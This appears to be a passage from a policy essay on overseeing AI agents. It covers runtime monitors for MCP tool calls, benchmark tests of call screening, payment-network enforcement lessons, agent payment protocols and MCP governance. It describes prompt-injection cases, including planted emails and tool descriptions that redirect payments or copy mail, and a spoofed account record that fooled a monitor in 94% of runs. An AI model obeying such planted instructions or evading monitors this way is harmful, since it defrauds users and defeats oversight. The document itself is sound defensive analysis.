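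The rule "answer every customer eventually" is not a safety property, because the agent may still answer however long a customer has waited. If the rule has a deadline, an agent can definitely break it, but a monitor still can't enforce it by blocking calls. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) points out that a monitor can observe time passing but can't prevent it. An auditor could therefore discover that a refund was late and penalise the deployer, but blocking the agent's calls would not have produced the refund.

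### Rules that compare possible runs

The rule "Never let private data influence a public message" is even harder to check from tool calls. A company's agent might answer journalists' questions and have access to the board's plans. If the board isn't planning a merger, the agent says so, and if it is, the agent replies "no comment". Neither reply contains a confidential word, and a monitor watching either run would find nothing wrong. But a journalist who knows the agent's habits can learn about the merger from "no comment", because the agent would have replied differently if the board's plans had been different.

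Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) calls this kind of rule a hyperproperty. Such a rule applies to the whole set of runs that a system could produce, so nobody can check it by looking at one run. One test is to give the press agent altered board plans and compare its replies, repeating this many times because a language model's output varies. Someone who controls the host could run this test, but an overseer who only receives tool calls can't.

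The overseer can enforce a stricter rule instead. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. For the press agent, the equivalent rule would ban answering journalists after opening the board's plans. That would prevent the leak, but it would also stop every harmless reply. Schneider warns that a stricter rule can have serious drawbacks, and in the extreme case it forbids everything.

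### Editing messages and tracking data

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that monitors that can also suppress or insert actions can enforce more rules than monitors that can only halt a program. Suppose every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A monitor with these powers can hold the payment until the program issues the confirmation, then release both. As Ray notes, a gate that decides on each call immediately can't do this, because it can't take back a payment it has let through. An MCP gateway that holds calls would have some of this extra power, but it would still check only one run at a time, so it would miss the press agent's leak.

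Tracking where data came from makes the stricter rules less crude. The system labels private data and anything derived from it, so the monitor can stop messages containing private data and let others through. *Trident* (2026) describes a monitor that records which tool, record and field a value came from and checks each call against a policy before it runs.

How well a rule can be checked from tool calls alone depends on the tools. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a file copied from a private one. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, the rule can track the copies. With a general shell tool, each call is a line of commands, and the rule can only be approximate. This is a serious limitation for coding agents, which rely heavily on the shell.

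Once private text is part of a language model's input, anything the model writes may depend on it. A cautious system therefore has to label all later output as private, which is nearly as restrictive as the original ban on sending messages.

### When the same call can be right or wrong

A payment can be impossible to judge without knowing what the agent did earlier. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two test runs in which an agent reads an inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the agent pays an account that appears in the transaction history. In the other, an attacker's email tells the agent to "pay the March difference" into the attacker's account. Both payment requests are valid in form, but they differ in where the agent found the account number.

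An overseer who sees every tool call and reply can check whether the number came from the transaction history. Approvals are harder to find, because users often give them in conversation. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a set of test tasks in which agents serve airline and retail customers. In 52.5% of the runs, the user explicitly gave permission before the agent changed a booking or an order. But none of the 26 tools recorded this permission, so the tool calls alone would not show that the user had given it.

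Ray measured how much the missing context matters, using 123 pairs of proposed actions. Within each pair, the action and the instruction behind it were identical, but one instruction came from the user and the other from text returned by a tool. A judge that saw only the action could do no better than chance (50%). When also shown the source of the instruction, a language model with 7 billion parameters scored 96.7% at rating the unauthorised action as more suspicious. One with 3 billion scored only 56.1%, so context helps only if the judge can use it.

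Some monitors are designed to use context beyond the calls themselves. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, whose decisions depend partly on which model output led to a call and which approvals came before it. Much of this information is normally available only at the host, and sending it to an overseer would reveal far more about the user than the calls do.

An overseer with access to only one tool server can miss violations that span several. If an agent with a $500 limit pays $300 through one bank and $300 through another, each bank sees a permitted payment. Wei and Xiong describe a similar problem across tasks. Someone who splits a purchase into ten tasks, each with a $500 budget, can spend $5,000 without exceeding any limit. They propose a shared ledger that reserves money before each payment and keeps a total across tasks. To enforce the $500 limit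 across both banks, the ledger would need information from both.

### Sixteen harmful calls in 1.6 million

Many harmful calls don't break any simple rule, so overseers may also want software that estimates how suspicious a call looks. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) recommends that companies use anomaly detection, among other controls. Anomaly detection's usefulness depends heavily on how rare harmful calls are.

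Snap's employees and internal agent make about 1.6 million tool calls in a week. If 16 of those calls were harmful, a detector that catches 90% of harmful calls would raise about 14 true alarms (16 × 0.9). If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless calls, it would also raise about 1,600 false alarms (1,599,984 × 0.001), so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, the week's alarms will take about 135 hours, or more than three full-time jobs. If the detector automatically blocks the calls it flags, it will block 1,600 legitimate ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 111,000. Card networks have the same problem when they score payments for fraud.

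A narrower rule can help a great deal. Suppose 1% of the calls are payments to new recipients, and 12 of the 16 harmful calls are among them. The table compares checking only these payments with checking every call or a random 1%, assuming the detector is equally accurate in all three cases.

| Calls checked | Number | Harmful calls included | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 1,600,000 | 16 | About 14 | About 1,600 |
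| Payments to new recipients | 16,000 | 12 | About 11 | About 16 |
| Random 1% | 16,000 | 0.16 on average | 0.14 on average | About 16 |

With the narrower rule, about two alarms in five are real, but the detector never examines the other four harmful calls. Random sampling reduces the work but doesn't make an alarm more likely to be real. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the 16 harmful calls is about 15%. Sampling works better for auditing common faults, such as a deployer regularly skipping a required approval, than for finding a rare crime.

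### Tests of permission limits

Permission limits avoid much of this problem because they forbid certain actions without estimating how suspicious each one is. AgentBound, which confines a tool server to the resources listed in its manifest, is one of the better-tested examples. Bühler and colleagues tried it on a malicious server of their own and 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It kept their server from reading a private login key and stopped two others from sending data to an attacker's address. The researchers count nine attacks in the public collections that AgentBound can prevent, all of which need a file, command or address outside the permitted ones.

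AgentBound did not stop a time-zone server whose tool description included instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to a different wallet. The agent would make the transfer with a permitted tool through a permitted service, and only the recipient would change. AgentBound also failed to stop an attack on a database that the server was allowed to use.

The evidence on lost function is indirect. Bühler and colleagues compared automatically generated manifests for 48 servers with handwritten ones, and 787 of 816 entries matched. Of the 29 errors, 23 left out a permission that the human author had included, so the server might be unable to do part of its job. The comparison doesn't show how many ordinary tasks would fail. Running a server inside AgentBound also added about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to its startup time, on top of the tiny delay on each operation.

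Access control by effects could stop the redirected transfer. Wei and Xiong, who proposed it in November 2026, point out that permission to use a tool called `mail.send` doesn't specify which mail an agent may send. They would instead grant permission for a particular task, such as reading expense receipts and sending a summary to Alice. Every tool would also have a signed "effect contract" stating what a call with given inputs can do.

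Suppose one of the receipts contains a hidden instruction to copy the summary to Bob, and the agent obeys and tries to send the email. A checkpoint looks up the call's effects, finds a disclosure to Bob that the grant doesn't allow, and blocks the call. It doesn't have to recognise the hidden instruction or understand the agent's reasoning. The checkpoint also blocks any call to a tool that has no contract.

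Wei and Xiong prove that no effect outside the grant can occur if every contract lists everything a call can do and every effect passes a checkpoint. Both conditions are hard to meet. The unofficial Postmark server that secretly copied users' emails is unlikely to have declared the copying in its contract, and many actions bypass MCP. Someone also has to write a precise grant, because if the user has allowed the agent to write to either Alice or Bob, a hidden instruction can still make it choose Bob.

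Wei and Xiong compare their proposal with 55 existing systems but have not tested it on any tasks, so nobody knows how much harm it would block, how much useful work it would prevent or how long the checks would take in practice.

### Tests of call screening

Kekatos and colleagues tested rules for sequences of tool calls on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in which an agent does office work, banking or travel planning while attackers plant instructions in the text it reads. Five general rules required approval before actions such as deleting data, paying money or sending information out. The rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs.

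The false alarms arose mainly because AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so a rule that required approval for payments flagged every payment. At these rates, a deployer that ran 100,000 tasks, ten of which contained a successful attack, would get about 29,000 false alarms and seven true ones.

A more specific rule flagged a payment only if the recipient had not already appeared in the account's records. In the banking tasks, this cut false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs, but it also lowered detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. At first, an attacker could fool the rule by adding a line that looked like an account record and contained the attacker's account. This cancelled the alarm in 94% of the runs the rule had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by trusting a recipient only if the name came in reply to a lookup that the agent had actually made. The fix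 did not reduce detection or add false alarms, and a gateway that sees both requests and replies could apply it.

Recordings can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal, so Ray ran a small agent on AgentDojo while a language model checked its calls, and repeated the 949 runs with different checkers.

| Checker | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
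| None | 45 | None | 25.4% |
| Model with 7 billion parameters | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| Model with 3 billion parameters | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The smaller checker stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. The larger one interfered little with useful work, but its reduction in attacks was small enough to be due to chance. Blocking also changed the agent's behaviour. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks with and without the smaller checker, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but five succeeded only with it. Ray's agent completed a quarter of its tasks even without a checker, so the exact figures may not apply to more capable agents.

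None of these tests used traffic from agents at work. Bühler and colleagues came closest in one respect by generating manifests for 296 popular MCP servers, but their attacks came from test collections. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) also relied on fixed recordings, which make results easier to reproduce but leave out agents' reactions. Benchmarks probably contain far more attacks than an ordinary working week, so they can hide the false-alarm problem.

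A trial in several companies would provide much better evidence. The companies could run screening rules on ordinary traffic without blocking anything, while testers planted a few harmful tasks. One group of reviewers would see only the calls to a single server, another would see all the calls, and a third would also see the users' conversations with the agent. If reviewers who saw only the calls to one bank's server found most of the planted frauds and raised few false alarms, a financial regulator would not need to see the conversations. If only the third group did well, the judgement would have to be made at the host, or users would have to give up much more privacy.

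## What payment networks show about enforcement at a chokepoint

Card networks already enforce rules on millions of businesses, mostly without a government order. If they do this well, people who want oversight built into MCP can copy their approach. Supporters of a neutral protocol need to know whether the networks' power comes from their technology or their contracts. Opponents of chokepoints need evidence that this power hurts people who have done nothing wrong.

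### How a card payment works

Suppose a customer buys a 60-euro lamp online with a Visa card. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how such a payment passes between five parties: the customer, the bank that issued the card, the card network, the shop's bank (the acquiring bank) and the shop.

The shop sends the card number and the price to its acquiring bank, which uses Visa's network to ask the issuing bank for approval. The issuing bank can consider the customer's balance, the country and the merchant category code, which is a four-digit number for the shop's line of business. If it approves, it reserves the 60 euros and sends its answer back to the shop. The money moves later, often the next day, in a batch with other payments.

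Visa normally deals with a shop only through the acquiring bank, which has a contract with each of them. If the shop sells counterfeit watches, Visa can fine the bank, and the bank can recover the fine from the shop or close its account. The bank also has its own reason to be careful, because it must cover customers' refunds if the shop disappears. An ordinary shop may pay less than 2% of its sales for card processing, while a high-risk seller using a middleman may pay 10% or more. Banks and middlemen commonly hold back another 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller accused of a crime can lose all of it.

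The final penalty is exclusion. Visa can stop a bank from offering merchant accounts. GoDaddy explains that when a processor closes a merchant's account for fraud or breaking the rules, it can add the merchant to MATCH, a Mastercard list that other processors use to screen applicants. One processor's decision can therefore affect whether others accept the merchant.

Category codes let a network regulate a whole trade at once. In June 2011, Visa classified pharmacy codes as high risk and increased its fines. Banks needed $100 million in equity capital to take on new high-risk online merchants.

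### A privately written security standard

The networks use the same contracts to enforce the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which dates from 2004. It applies to every business that stores, processes or transmits card data. Its twelve requirements include logging access to card numbers and encrypting them when they are sent over public networks. A council founded by five card companies maintains the standard and accredits assessors, but the networks and acquiring banks enforce it. Merchants with more than six million transactions a year on one network need a yearly on-site assessment. Most smaller merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire.

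An assessment covers a company's systems at one point in time, and the company chooses and pays the assessor. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, about two months before thieves began copying the details of 40 million cards from its tills. The payment processor Heartland had also passed before the theft it disclosed in January 2009. Visa's head of risk then argued that no company had turned out to be compliant at the time of its breach. Anyone who accepts that argument will attribute every breach to a company's failure to comply, which makes it hard to learn whether the standard works.

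Challenging a penalty is hard too. After a breach at the shoe retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's two banks more than 13 million dollars. The banks collected the money from Genesco, which had to sue Visa to dispute the charge.

### The banks behind spam

The best evidence that enforcement through payments works comes from research on spam. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) looked for the weakest point in the spam business. The researchers gathered almost a billion web addresses from three months of spam, visited the sites and worked out which sales organisation was behind each one. They then bought goods from the sites.

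A single sale made through spam could involve many countries. In one case, a network of hijacked computers sent an email advertising Viagra. The shop had registered its web address with a Russian company, and it hosted its website in Brazil and its payment page in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills came from India.

The researchers obtained bank details for 76 purchases, which had gone through only 13 banks. Three banks served the sellers of more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam.

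The banks were a good target because they were slow to replace, as well as concentrated. Domain registration was also concentrated, with a single Russian company, NauNet, having registered almost 40% of the advertised web domains, but a spammer who lost a domain could get another for less than a dollar. A new bank account took days or weeks to arrange. Even among middlemen who specialised in risky clients, Levchenko and colleagues found none that offered one in under five days. In four months of further purchases, they saw only one new bank.

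The 95% figure is a share of spam volume, not sales, and is based on the assumption that all of an organisation's sites used the same bank, which repeat purchases largely supported. The researchers suggested that American issuing banks could refuse certain online payments to blacklisted banks. They expected direct pressure on the acquiring banks to work more slowly, partly because the sales might be legal in those banks' countries. They had not tested either approach.

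### What happened when sellers lost their accounts

Owners of drug and software brands soon began buying counterfeit goods undercover, which let the card network identify the seller's account. They then complained to the network, which told the acquiring bank to act or face a fine.

McCoy and colleagues followed 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 counterfeit software programmes for two years. They attempted 676 orders and completed 429, through 30 banks, and learned the dates of about 170 complaints. With few exceptions, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened when the researchers next made purchases after an account went out of use.

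| Next purchases | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Succeeded through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| None succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints pushed pharmacies to new banks but did not make them more likely to stop selling. Among software sellers, the share with no further sales doubled. The software numbers are small, and the comparison is not a controlled experiment because the brand owners chose their targets. But other evidence also suggests that complaints can stop software sales. One software manufacturer had pursued every programme and each new account the programme opened, and a participant in a Russian-language forum reported that all the programmes had closed.

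Complaints against pharmacies were less thorough but still hurt sellers. One pharmacy advertiser said Visa was "burning us with napalm". A test purchase cost a few tens of dollars, while a seller forced to change banks could lose more than a million dollars in withheld revenue.

The sellers adapted in several ways. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned customers to confirm orders, and some demanded identity documents or a prescription, which made undercover purchases harder. These checks also drove away real customers. After one programme began asking for photo ID, an advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders went through. Two software programmes stopped selling products from the manufacturer that had complained. They kept their banks and continued to sell counterfeits of other brands.

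Other sellers disguised what they were selling. In 2010 almost 90% of pharmacy payments carried the right category code, but in the last two months of the study about 70% carried a wrong one, such as the code for grocery stores. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency's account. Bitcoin and PayPal did not keep software sellers in business.

The contest continued after the study. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* described how rogue processors shared blacklists of suspected test buyers. An overseer of agents should expect similar evasion. If a gateway checks payment types, some deployers will mislabel their payments, and if a regulator runs undercover tool servers to test deployers' logs, deployers will try to recognise those servers.

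### WikiLeaks loses its donations

WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables in late November 2010. Within about ten days, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped processing donations to it. American officials had condemned the publication, but no court had ordered a blockade or found WikiLeaks guilty of a crime. In January 2011 the US Treasury said it did not have the evidence to put WikiLeaks on a sanctions list. The payment companies had decided for themselves that WikiLeaks broke their terms of service, which prohibited illegal activity. WikiLeaks claimed that the blockade had cost it 95% of its revenue.

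The most successful challenge came from DataCell, an Icelandic company that collected donations for WikiLeaks and sued Valitor, which processed Visa payments in Iceland, for breach of contract. In April 2013, almost two and a half years after the donations stopped, Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Valitor to reopen the account or pay a daily fine. DataCell could win because it had a contract with Valitor, whereas donors had no comparable claim.

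### Operation Choke Point

The US Department of Justice tried to use banks in a similar way. In 2013 it started Operation Choke Point to stop fraudsters who took money from people's bank accounts. It investigated the banks and payment processors that served the fraudsters, and issued more than 50 subpoenas under a 1989 law on financial fraud. In January 2014 Four Oaks, a small North Carolina bank, agreed to pay $1.2 million after the department accused it of ignoring signs of fraud.

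The department had a legal basis for its investigations but could not easily control their effects. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had published examples of high-risk merchants that included payday lenders, gun sellers and pornography alongside scams. Lawful businesses complained that banks were closing their accounts to avoid trouble. The FDIC withdrew the examples in July 2014. The Justice Department's internal ethics office later found that its lawyers had not improperly targeted lawful lenders. In August 2017, the department confirmed that the operation was over.

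Nobody has established how many lawful businesses lost accounts because of Operation Choke Point. Those that did had no official order to appeal, because their banks had made the decision. Payday lenders sued the regulators in 2014 and did not settle until 2019.

### Adult content and games

Payment companies' contracts often restrict lawful trades. PayPal's *Acceptable Use Policy*, for example, restricts sexual products, online pharmacies and securities brokers. In December 2020 Mastercard and Visa stopped card payments on Pornhub after a New York Times column about videos of rape and child abuse on the site. Within days, this led Pornhub to remove most of its videos, which public authorities had not achieved. Pornhub removed them because it had not verified who had uploaded them.

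From October 2021, Mastercard required banks to make sure adult sites verified the age and consent of the people shown. In August 2021, OnlyFans, a site where many performers sell explicit material, announced it would ban such material and blamed its banks, then reversed the decision within a week.

In July 2025 an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, urged payment companies to stop serving the game shops Steam and itch.io because they sold games depicting rape and incest. Steam removed some adult games and banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. The much smaller itch.io hid all its adult games, including lawful ones, from search while it reviewed them.

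Mastercard stated on 1 August that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on these shops. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had not dealt with it directly, but that payment processors had cited Mastercard's rule about transactions that could damage its brand. Both accounts may be true. Mastercard wrote a broad rule, the processors interpreted it, and the shops removed or hid the games. Developers whose games disappeared could not appeal to a company that accepted responsibility for the decision.

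Later that month, a US executive order directed bank regulators to stop using "reputation risk" to justify pressuring banks, and cited Operation Choke Point as an abuse. The order did not give game developers a right of appeal against a card network.

Designers of a similar system for agents could avoid some of these problems by requiring anyone who blocks an agent to identify themselves, give a reason and answer an appeal by a deadline. The card networks became powerful without such duties, and people harmed by their decisions have had to seek remedies afterwards.

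### Money as a tool that someone can take back

Denton wants to apply this kind of control to agents. Giving a trained model new tools can make it far more capable, which the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling". Money is such a tool, because an agent with money can hire people or buy computing power to run copies of itself. But a bank can withdraw an agent's access to money and restore it later. Denton therefore calls financial access "reversible unhobbling", and would relax the controls if fears about agents proved exaggerated.

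Denton adds a fifth possible measure, stricter management of the software interfaces through which agents reach financial services. The other four are the wallet register, payment caps, alerts for unusual activity and emergency cut-off powers. Limits on what an agent may buy could replace or accompany the caps.

Spending caps and wallet registration would serve different purposes. Denton mentions a journalist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking. A $20 cap would have stopped the purchase, but registering the wallet would only have helped someone trace it.

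Under this plan, people would keep their present financial freedom, while agents would get a separate, restricted tier. Banks would therefore have to distinguish an agent's payments from its owner's, which is difficult if the agent types the owner's card number into a website.

Enforcement at a chokepoint can be reversed, which is an advantage over permanently limiting a model, but the WikiLeaks case weakens that advantage. A network can restore payments in seconds, yet WikiLeaks' donors waited for years because no one who could restore them had to act.

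Denton expects cryptocurrency to leave most of this control intact. Most suppliers and workers still want ordinary money, so an agent usually has to exchange its coins through a regulated business. Denton also expects large exchanges and issuers of stablecoins (digital coins tied to a currency such as the dollar) to become chokepoints themselves. The argument about exchanging coins is weaker for an agent that earns stablecoins and spends them directly on computing services, because it may never need to exchange them.

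### How agents pay

Several new protocols try to make agents' payments recognisable. Of these, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which can work alongside MCP and A2A, specifies permissions in the most detail. Suppose Tom wants an agent to buy running shoes for up to 100 euros while he sleeps. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the following steps.

Tom first approves two "open mandates", signed records that limit what the agent may buy and how it may pay, on a screen run by ordinary software, not a language model. The agent finds shoes for 90 euros, and the shop signs the order. The agent then signs two "closed mandates" for that order. The one about the goods goes to the shop. The one about the payment goes to the company that holds Tom's card details, and may also go to the card network. Each recipient must check its mandate against Tom's limits and return an error if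 the check fails. Signed receipts complete the record of what Tom allowed and what the agent did, for use in a dispute.

An overseer at the card network would learn that an agent had paid 90 euros, but would need the shop's or agent's documents to find out what it had bought. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep these documents or how to retrieve them. It also relies on the agent to follow an important rule, which is not to use Tom's permission for a second order unless it has received a rejection for the first. A shop alone can't tell whether the agent has already used the permission elsewhere, though the company holding Tom's card details might notice.

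According to PayPal, the original version of AP2 also showed issuing banks whether an agent was involved and whether its user was present. That information would help banks operate Denton's two tiers.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol focuses on identifying the agent. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, explains how an agent signs its requests to a shop's website and marks each one as browsing or paying. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, checks the signature against Visa's directory of registered agents. A time limit and a single-use number prevent an impostor from reusing the request. In Lohe and Allen's example, the signature covers the address of the page but not the goods or the price. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that Visa agents can also send information that helps the shop recognise the customer.

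Mastercard's Agent Pay uses the same kind of signature and has its own directory. Electronic Payments International reports that agents must register and pass verification before they can make payments. Mastercard is adding Verifiable Intent, a record of the customer's instructions and the resulting purchase. Merchants and issuing banks can check parts of this record without seeing the rest (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*).

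x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase created, suits very small payments between programs. A website asks for a payment, and the agent signs a transfer from its wallet. A service called a facilitator can check the signature and complete the transfer on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

| Protocol | What the user or agent signs | Who can refuse | What an overseer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
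| AP2 | The user's limits, the order and the payment | The shop, the holder of the card details, the card network and the payment processor | The amount, from payment companies; the goods, from the shop |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | A web request marked as browsing or paying | Visa, by not approving the agent; the shop; the issuing bank | Registered agents and card payments, from Visa; visits, from the shop |
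| Mastercard's Agent Pay | A similar request, and the user's instructions if Verifiable Intent is in use | Mastercard, by not registering the agent; the shop; the issuing bank | The same kinds of records, plus any instructions the parties disclose |
| x402 | The two wallets and the amount | The seller and any facilitator it uses | The wallets, amount and time on the public ledger, but no names or goods |

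The card-based protocols add information to a system in which people can already refuse a payment. x402 depends less on such people. Coinbase runs a facilitator that declines payments involving sanctioned wallets. It has processed more than 100 million payments worth a total of $28 million on two blockchains, or less than 30 cents each on average. But Coinbase points out that anyone can run a facilitator, and a seller can do the work itself, so a payment that Coinbase refuses can still go through.

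CryptoSlate expects political pressure to fall on the companies that run facilitators. The issuer of a stablecoin is a stronger chokepoint. Circle, for example, can freeze its USDC in a particular wallet, whichever facilitator the seller uses. This supports Denton's second point about cryptocurrency, but if sellers accepted a coin that nobody can freeze, an agent could switch to it.

The established networks Visa and Mastercard have also joined the newer system. They are among the 40 members of the x402 Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in July to look after the protocol. AAIF's *How does agentic commerce work* explains that no open standard yet exists for the limited card credentials that agents use. Each company's credentials work only with its own network, so the card networks keep much of their power to refuse payments.

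Signed messages also help only if software checks them properly. AAIF cites July 2026 research that found 33 vulnerabilities in three platforms that let agents make purchases. Some attacks exploited weak checks and worked regardless of which model the agent used.

It is too early to know which of these protocols will matter most. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared downloads and programming activity for agent protocols and found that the most heavily announced were often not the most widely used.

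Registration with a card network could also give agents access to much of the web. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would let a website admit every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard while blocking most other automated visitors. This would give two payment companies influence over agents that only compare prices, on top of the bans that platforms already impose.

### What an open protocol lacks

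Visa can enforce its rules because banks have to join its network, sign its contracts and pay its fines. Its fees help pay for investigations. A merchant's acquiring bank also has money at risk when the merchant cheats. By contrast, anyone can use MCP without joining anything or paying a fee, and its maintainers can't fine a deployer or disconnect an agent. A tool server's operator may lose nothing if an agent misuses the server's data.

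In the spam studies, closing a merchant account worked because a replacement took weeks and the seller could lose a large sum. By contrast, an agent cut off from one MCP server can often register again under a new name for free, or use a different server. An MCP registration is therefore more like a spammer's web domain than a merchant account, and writing a rule into the protocol would not make it harder to replace.

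Organisations that use MCP could add the missing parts. A bank could require a verified customer, a contract and a deposit before letting an agent use its tool server, and an insurer or regulator could make the bank responsible for checking them. This again fits the neutral position, because the power comes from the bank. The bank could also exclude people unfairly, so it would need to give reasons and allow appeals, which payment networks often don't do.

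Researchers could apply the spam studies' method to agents. With the cooperation of several payment companies and tool operators, they could suspend some of their own test agents at random and measure how long each took to regain access, how it did so and what it cost. They could also appeal the suspensions and time the replies. If most agents returned within minutes under new names, blocking them would achieve little without stronger checks on the people behind them. If replacing an agent took weeks but reversing a mistaken suspension took a day, payment networks would be a good model for enforcement, at least for services that an agent can't easily replace.

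## Who can require a protocol to support oversight

People who want oversight built into MCP need someone who can change the specification and a way to make developers follow it. Supporters of a neutral protocol depend on lawmakers, because few deployers will give their records to an outsider unless the law requires it. Opponents of chokepoints want to know who would hold these powers and whether anyone could take them away.

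### How the IETF chooses its leaders

The IETF has no members. Anyone may take part in a working group as an individual, and governments have no delegations or reserved seats. Bucknall and colleagues quote a 1992 summary of its culture by David Clark, who co-wrote the end-to-end argument: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting." A proposal advances on rough consensus. The working group's chairs judge when participants' humming shows enough agreement, and must make sure the group has addressed objections. A steering group then gives final approval.

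Each year the IETF randomly draws ten active contributors to form a nominating committee, which appoints people to its most senior posts, on the steering group, the Internet Architecture Board and the board of the company that runs the IETF's affairs. One way to qualify for the draw is to have attended three of the last five meetings. Most leaders serve two-year terms, but the community can remove them early. If 20 qualified people sign a petition, a second randomly drawn committee considers the case and can dismiss the leader by a three-quarters majority.

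Companies still have a lot of influence. They pay employees to work on standards full time, and contributors from a handful of companies proposed many of the key protocols. An analysis cited by Bucknall and colleagues found that the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019. The analysis counted individuals rather than employers, so this share may partly reflect experience. Critics also say that a confrontational style of debate keeps non-profit organisations out. Although the meetings are open, a consumer group may not have anyone to send to three of them a year.

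### How MCP and the AAIF choose theirs

MCP has two lead maintainers, who hold their posts for life and have final authority over the protocol. Below them, six core maintainers make most technical decisions. Anyone can contribute, and regular contributors can become maintainers, but core and lead maintainers are appointed by invitation. Contributors have no procedure for removing a lead maintainer, and only the lead maintainers may propose changes to the governance rules.

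The AAIF, which looks after MCP and five other projects, sells membership in tiers. Its charter limits the top tier, platinum, to eight members. Amazon's cloud division AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have filled those places since the foundation's launch. Each appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews new projects, and one to the technical committee. All of MCP's lead and core maintainers work for these eight companies, and one of the lead maintainers chairs the technical committee.

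For the first three years, any platinum member that has contributed a project can veto new rules, further projects, changes to the charter or a higher limit on platinum members. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this gives Anthropic, Block and OpenAI each a veto.

Some of this is normal for the Linux Foundation, which has many similar funds that give larger sponsors more say. Bucknall and colleagues compared the AAIF with two of them: the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the widely used server software Kubernetes, and the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts a toolkit for building AI models.

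| | AAIF and MCP | CNCF and Kubernetes | PyTorch Foundation and PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on platinum members | Eight | None | None |
| Board seats for gold members | One in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Board seats for silver members | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Leadership of the project | Two lead maintainers for life | Seven people elected by contributors for two years | A lead maintainer whom the core maintainers can remove |

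The CNCF also reserves a separate board for companies that use its software but don't sell it, and its charter lists neutrality as a value. The AAIF has no equivalent of either. A hospital or bank that runs thousands of agents could join the AAIF and still have no vote on its direction.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that the lead maintainers could favour their employers' products or refuse a security measure that their employers dislike, but don't claim that anyone has abused these powers. The maintainers could refuse oversight measures in the same way. If a regulator wanted every host to keep an audit log, the people deciding whether to require it would work for companies that make hosts, and nobody outside could overrule them.

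### The case for concentrated control

A small leadership can act quickly. Bucknall and colleagues accept that MCP's structure may help its security, or even be necessary for it, because leaders can prioritize a protective feature without waiting for thousands of people to agree. The maintainers' decision to break compatibility in July 2026 supports this. The IETF can't do anything similar for the internet, where each network decides for itself when to upgrade.

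Bucknall and colleagues borrow political science's distinction between government by the people and government for the people. A protocol that a few companies control could still serve its users well. But quick decisions about the protocol help an overseer only if those who control it want what the overseer wants.

Defenders also say that a project growing this fast needs firm leadership and can open up later. It may, but only the AAIF's veto period has an end date, and any change to MCP's own rules has to start with the two people whose power it might reduce.

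Anyone who dislikes MCP's leadership can copy the code and start a competing version, but the companies most able to support one already sit on the AAIF's board. The threat of a competing version might restrain leaders who annoyed several of those companies at once. It gives little protection to people who are only affected by what agents do.

### From logging to auditing

The IETF has begun to consider a common way to audit agents. In May 2026, Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson, Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT and Pam Dingle of Microsoft asked for a session on the subject, called AUDIT. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, wrote that existing logs and login systems each capture part of what happened, but nobody can reliably connect a user's request to the actions that several companies' agents took as a result. The IETF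 declined that first request on 6 July, but in November it held a "birds of a feather" session on the subject, its term for an initial discussion of a topic, at its meeting in San Francisco.

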